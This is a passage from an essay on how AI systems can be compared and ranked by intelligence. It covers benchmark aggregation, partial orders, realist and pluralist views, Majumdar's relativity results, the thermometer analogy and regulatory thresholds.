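Alexander counts only which system wins in each environment, so a lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. He defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 would change nothing else about it. But ignoring the size of a lead also loses information. If the scores have a common unit, summing them gives a complete ranking without cycles, and introducing a third system does not change the order of the first two. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out because it covers only rules that use rankings.

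Combining the measures is difficult because it requires a common unit. Suppose system X scores 80% on an exam and has a rating of 1,000 in a game, while system Y scores 60% and has a rating of 1,100. Adding the numbers puts Y ahead, by 1,160 to 1,080. Dividing the ratings by 10 first puts X ahead, by 180 to 170, although the performances are the same.

Converting scores to percentages does not by itself make them comparable because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, 75% on one task is seldom equivalent to 75% on another. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say that the usual practice of averaging benchmark scores follows "unspoken utilitarian principles", since it treats a gain on one task as making up for an equal loss on another. They propose voting rules instead, which don't require scores to share a unit but are subject to Arrow's theorem.

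Another common solution is to divide each score by how much the tested systems' scores vary on that test. Zhu does this before analysing the benchmarks, one of which uses ratings instead of percentages. It works well for studying correlations, but if it is used to rank systems, the ranking depends on which other systems were tested. In the example, adding a system with an extremely low exam score would increase the variation in exam scores and shrink X's lead on the exam, which could put Y ahead overall.

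A general factor can also be used to weight the tests, but the weights reflect how the tests correlate in a particular sample, not how important each test is. If a set contains ten mathematics tests and one test of learning, the factor will mostly measure mathematics. Universal intelligence and the AGI score both have a common unit by design, but universal intelligence still depends on the choice of reference machine, and the AGI score depends on the choice of weights.

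### Ranking without weights

Some systems can be ranked without weights or common units. If system X does at least as well as system Y on every measure and better on at least one, X ranks above Y however the measures are weighted, as long as no weight is negative and the measures on which X leads have some weight. If each system leads on some measure, this method leaves the pair unranked, so mathematicians call the result a partial order. The method avoids the conflict in Arrow's theorem by not requiring a complete ranking.

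The more closely the measures agree, the more of a ranking this leaves. If 12 tests were unrelated, they would all rank only about one pair of systems in 2,000 the same way. If a single general factor made the tests all correlate at 0.8, and scores were normally distributed, they would agree on about two pairs in five. A strong general factor therefore makes many comparisons safe, but not all. Some reversals will also be due to chance, so a sensible rule would ignore differences smaller than the measurement error.

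Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if two systems are completely general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Completely general systems could therefore always be ranked by capability if everyone accepted the same measure of difficulty.

Applying this rule to the comparison systems settles only a few pairs. The table uses the verdicts available so far and follows Choi in judging intelligence density by how it grows.

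| Pair | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human and ELIZA | Human ranks above | No measure puts ELIZA ahead |
| Language-model agent and its model | Agent ranks above | No available verdict puts the model ahead |
| AIXI and NARS | No order | Universal intelligence favours AIXI, Wang's definition favours NARS |
| Chess engine and ELIZA | No order | ELIZA wins some imitation games, the engine leads on Levels of AGI |
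| Lookup table and frozen language model | No order | The table is better at the imitation game, but Block's requirement excludes it |
| Adult human and frozen language model | No order | The model can win at the imitation game, people lead on most other measures |

The agent's ranking above its model is provisional, because several measures have no result for one or both of them. If the added memory or tools made performance worse on even one new test, neither would rank above the other.

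The human and the language model are unranked largely because the imitation game reverses their order. Someone who thinks the game is a poor measure of intelligence could leave it out, which would remove this reversal. But a partial order provides no reason to leave out any measure, so excluding the game requires an argument about what intelligence is.

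## The dispute over a single definition

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one property that some tests measure better than others. If it were, leaving the imitation game out of a comparison would be easy to justify. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides researchers into realists and pluralists. Realists hold that a single process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are several such processes, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that no universal standard exists for ranking them.

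Few researchers fit either description exactly. A researcher may believe in one underlying process but test each domain separately because no universal test is practical yet. Oldenburg and colleagues count both AIXI and Chollet's puzzles as realist, but Chollet is a doubtful case, since he thinks researchers can measure intelligence only relative to a chosen range of tasks.

### The realist case

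In an early report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argued for a single formal, objective measure of intelligence. Some human intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic, which are trivial for a computer. Separate tests for each kind of entity, like those already used for children and adults, would not show how a monkey compares with a learning algorithm.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) hypothesises that AI systems have stable hidden attributes. Consistent and predictive results from a measurement model count as evidence that such an attribute is real. Language models' results on some benchmarks do predict their results on others, which offers some support for the hypothesis. But a score can predict well without measuring what its name suggests. Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability because both increase with age.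 A general score for language models could similarly reflect how much training each one received.

Realists also disagree about what intelligence is. Choi holds that it is computation and therefore measurable, Chattopadhyay that it is making rare outcomes more likely, and Joseph Chen that it is predicting and benefiting from predictions. So far none of these proposals has displaced the others, though a realist can reasonably answer that sciences often begin with rival measures.

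### The pluralist case

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate pluralism with desert ants. An ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which direction, then heads straight home. If it walks 30 metres north and 40 metres east, it knows the nest is 50 metres away. This method works well in an open desert but badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that the best method depends on the environment, so no method is best overall.

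Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a category human observers impose, and that ants merely follow chemical gradients. This answer doesn't fit the desert ant, which measures distance and direction, and whether it gets home doesn't depend on what an observer calls the problem. Pluralists have a stronger argument when they ask how much weight performance in the desert should get relative to performance in the forest, since a universal ranking needs an answer to that question.

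Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If any strategy that suits its environment is intelligent, every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as a system's efficiency or the danger it poses to others. A milder pluralism avoids this problem by allowing comparisons at a particular task, so a chess engine can be better than a person at chess without being more or less intelligent overall.

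### Two readings of the same results

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the two sides interpret the same evidence differently.

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tasks | Progress towards one general ability | Developers have optimised for their own benchmarks |
| Abilities appear suddenly at a certain size | A real change in the model | Often an effect of pass-or-fail scoring |
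| Models fail at planning or physical common sense | Missing parts that engineers can add | Signs of a different kind of cognition |

Scoring can make steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose successive models get each digit of a ten-digit answer right 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. They then get the whole answer right about 3%, 35% and 90% of the time. But a realist can accept this explanation too, because it concerns how the answers are scored and not how many abilities produce them.

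For larger models, Oldenburg and colleagues contrast two papers. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeats an engineer's joke that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell wrote in 2021, two years before GPT-4 appeared, so the contrast is less direct than it seems.

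Some of the disagreement is also more open to evidence than Oldenburg and colleagues suggest. If a failure reflects a fundamental mismatch, better engineering should not easily remove it. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose during 2026, which is evidence against a fundamental mismatch in the case of unfamiliar games, though it doesn't show that models and people learn the games by the same process.

### Wang's rule and Stone's reply

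Wang claims that AI systems built on very different definitions of intelligence have no meaningful common measure. This would rule out ranking NARS against Deep Blue by intelligence, though not by skill at chess. Even different versions of NARS may have only a partial order, because one version can do better in some environments and worse in others. If people want a number, Wang suggests a percentile. A system more intelligent than 70% of comparable systems would have an "IQ" of 70, which could change as new systems joined the group.

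Wang nevertheless thinks NARS can be compared with people and animals, since they also adapt with limited knowledge and resources. This exception weakens his rule. Nobody designed people to satisfy a definition, so they must be comparable with NARS because of how they work. By the same reasoning, a language-model agent that keeps learning from its notes should be comparable too, whatever its developers intended.

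The computer scientist Peter Stone replied to Wang's paper on defining AI in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020). He accepts Wang's definition as one among many, but not as the single definition of AI. Each definition determines which features of human intelligence researchers ignore, so Stone thinks the field needs many definitions to study many features. He also warns that a narrow definition can be used to dictate which research counts as AI.

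Wang and Stone disagree less than it may appear, since Wang also finds value in definitions that he considers incompatible. Stone argues persuasively about how to organise a research field, but his argument doesn't settle how to measure a machine. He prefers to define AI broadly, as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, and that definition gives no way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent.

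### Strange intelligence

Agreeing on a definition may not produce a ranking either. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all possible goals and environments. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different number.

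Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI progresses along a line from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and propose dropping those categories. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI can far exceed people at one task and then make a mistake that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also caution that a high IQ test score, which may indicate broader abilities in people, doesn't show that a machine has them.

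The argument is strong against a complete ranking but weaker against ranking in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses more information the more weakly abilities are correlated, and among language models the correlations are strong. They also accept that a chess machine is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. Some comparisons therefore hold under any reasonable choice of weights, which is enough for a partial order.

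### *The Relativity of AGI*

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument about weights. To call an agent an AGI, someone must specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and limits on computation, time and other resources. The agent must then meet nine requirements relative to those choices, including breadth, adaptivity, transfer and robustness. Breadth requires it to reach a set score on all but a permitted share of the tasks.

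| Result | Claim | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | An agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another | It does better on some tasks than others |
| Fragility | A small shift in the distribution can destroy breadth | The agent fails some task, and the proof needs a shift larger than δ |
| Bounded transfer | Scores on practice tasks and new tasks differ by a limited amount on average | All the tasks come independently from the same distribution |
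| No distribution-free AGI | An agent's lowest average across all distributions is its score on its worst task | The number of tasks is finite |
| No universal robustness | Any change that harms performance on some tasks breaks the robustness requirement | The proof works only if the requirement tolerates no harmed tasks |
| No conclusive finite test | No finite sample can give the right verdict for every distribution | The distribution can be anything |
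| Undecidability | No program can correctly classify every agent | Agents can be arbitrary programs |

The relativity result correctly shows that a definition must specify a distribution over tasks, but it leaves open whether some distributions are better than others, which realists and pluralists dispute. Its proof assigns all the probability first to a task the agent does well, then to one it does badly. A chess engine would meet the breadth requirement if every task were chess, so anyone claiming that a system is general has to specify the tasks. Legg and Hutter's definition already specifies them through its weights, once someone chooses a reference machine.

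Majumdar overstates the fragility result by saying that an arbitrarily small shift is enough. Suppose δ is 5% and an agent fails on 1% of tasks. If 3% of the probability moves to other tasks, the agent fails on at most 4% and still passes. No shift of 4% or less can make it fail the test, so testers can use the same mathematics to calculate a safety margin.

The result about the worst task also supports more than Majumdar concludes. An agent that scores at least 60% on every task averages at least 60% under every distribution. Claims that hold under every distribution are therefore possible, but only for agents that do well on every task on the list.

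The transfer result supports ordinary testing. It shows that the average gap between practice scores and scores on new tasks is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the amount of information the adapted agent contains about them. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the limit is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller I lowers the limit, which makes practice results more reliable, although Majumdar concludes the opposite. If testers instead draw 1,000 new tasks from a stated distribution, the standard error of the average score is at most 1.6 percentage points.

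The proof about finite tests compares a distribution in which the agent never fails with one in which it fails more often than δ. With δ at 5%, a sample of 1,000 tasks would contain no failures in the first case and about 50 or more in the second, so a tester could easily tell them apart. The hard cases are failure rates very close to δ, a difficulty common to all measurements near a threshold.

The undecidability result uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs do. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If the tasks are finite and each agent must stop after a fixed number of steps, a tester can in principle run every task and calculate the result. Even without those limits, the theorem would exclude only a procedure that is right about every possible agent, so testers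 could still gather good evidence about a particular one.

### Temperature as a precedent

Realists can point to temperature, which people once measured with rival instruments and no independent way to check them. According to *Activation and Alignment* (2026), all the components of a thermometer existed for more than 1,500 years before anyone built one. Galileo's device of about 1593 showed that heat makes air expand, but it had no scale. The physician Santorio Santorio added one around 1610 and used the instrument in medicine. On this view, AI benchmarks may be like Galileo's device, able to show differences but not yet to measure them.

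*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* uses a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang to explain a circular problem raised by the first thermometers. To check a thermometer, people seemed to need the true temperature, which only a thermometer could give them. In The HPS Podcast, Chang calls the solution "epistemic iteration", which means starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

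Fixed points such as the freezing and boiling points of water helped standardize thermometers, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses them as a model for defining scales. But thermometers that agree at both points can disagree in between. A water thermometer marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling would read less than 30 when a mercury one reads 50. In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, removed this dependence on the fluid by defining temperature through an ideal heat engine. Such an engine can turn at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, which is about 27% between boiling and freezing water, whatever substance the engine uses.

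Universal intelligence is the closest equivalent to Kelvin's definition of temperature, which doesn't depend on the fluid in a thermometer. But universal intelligence scores still depend on the choice of reference machine, and changing the machine can even reverse a ranking.

Thermometers also disagreed mostly about how much hotter one thing was than another, and seldom about the order. A water thermometer, however, would get the order wrong between 0 and 4°C, where water contracts as it warms. Researchers could reject it because other fluids agreed on the order, and because heat flows from the hotter of two touching bodies to the colder. Intelligence has no such check, because a contest between two agents tests only the task at hand. No experiment shows whether to reject the definition that favours AIXI or the one that favours NARS.

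The history of temperature also supports keeping more than one definition. People used the word "heat" for both temperature and the quantity of heat until the chemist Joseph Black separated them in the eighteenth century. Melting ice absorbs enough heat to warm the same mass of water by about 80 degrees Celsius, yet its temperature doesn't rise. Present ability and the rate of learning may be a similar pair, both measurable but neither the true meaning of "intelligence". This history is a good reason to keep improving the measurements, but they may not converge on one number.

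### The cost of having no standard

Realists are right that the lack of a common standard causes problems. A friend of the Scientific American writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Without a fixed standard, nobody can show how much progress AI has made. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* adds that policymakers need comparisons with people to judge which jobs AI can automate and what risks it poses. Separate scales for each ability make these comparisons difficult, because the number of digits someone can remember and their level of reasoning have no common unit. Measuring each ability by the share of people who reach a given level would supply one, though the result would depend on which people were counted.

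*Unsocial Intelligence* describes a "deflationary" approach, in which researchers adopt a shared standard to compare systems consistently, without claiming that it is the only real one. The paper also warns that such standards rarely stay neutral, because calling something intelligent partly expresses approval. Levels of AGI, for example, began as a common language for researchers, but it leaves out physical tasks, which reflects a view about which abilities matter.

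### Measuring what a decision requires

Some researchers would give up the search for a general standard. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement and makes claims hard to refute. They add that praising a system for its generality lets developers put off deciding what it should be good at. They recommend setting many specific goals and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports a related proposal, published in *Science*, to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person.

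Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that careful definitions of AGI, such as Levels of AGI, reduce some of the problems, but they think the term will attract hype however researchers define it. If the field must have one goal, they suggest benefiting people. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, although researchers can test whether a particular product helps the people who use it.

In practice, this means identifying the property a decision depends on and measuring it. A hospital choosing software to find fractures in X-rays needs to know how many fractures each program misses among patients like its own. If one program misses 2% and another misses 6% but has a higher AGI score, that score is no reason to choose the second program. The hospital also doesn't have to decide whether intelligence is one property or several. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other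 "Alien" Intelligences)* gives another reason for direct tests, which is that a language model's benchmark results rarely predict what it can do in the real world.

This is harder for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Laws and contracts also need a threshold that a court can apply. Stone would regulate AI sector by sector, since it "is not one thing". Lea points out in *The Struggle To Define What Artificial Intelligence Actually Means* that regulators need to divide intelligence into abilities they can test, and that this division may not match definitions based on general intelligence.

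A law can set a threshold for AI systems without defining intelligence. The European Union's AI Act regulates many systems by their use, and Oldenburg and colleagues cite it as an example of the pluralist approach. As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easier to check than intelligence, but a capable model that needed less training can fall below the threshold. Contracts can also avoid defining intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, replaced a condition about AGI with fixed dates and a payment cap.

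Lawmakers could also list several dangerous abilities and regulate any model that has one of them, without deciding how much weight to give each ability. Each cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a voting age of 18, which still works. A more serious objection is that the list would cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. A general measure might flag a model whose dangerous ability is not on the list, which is a practical reason to use it alongside the specific tests, even if it doesn't measure a single real property.
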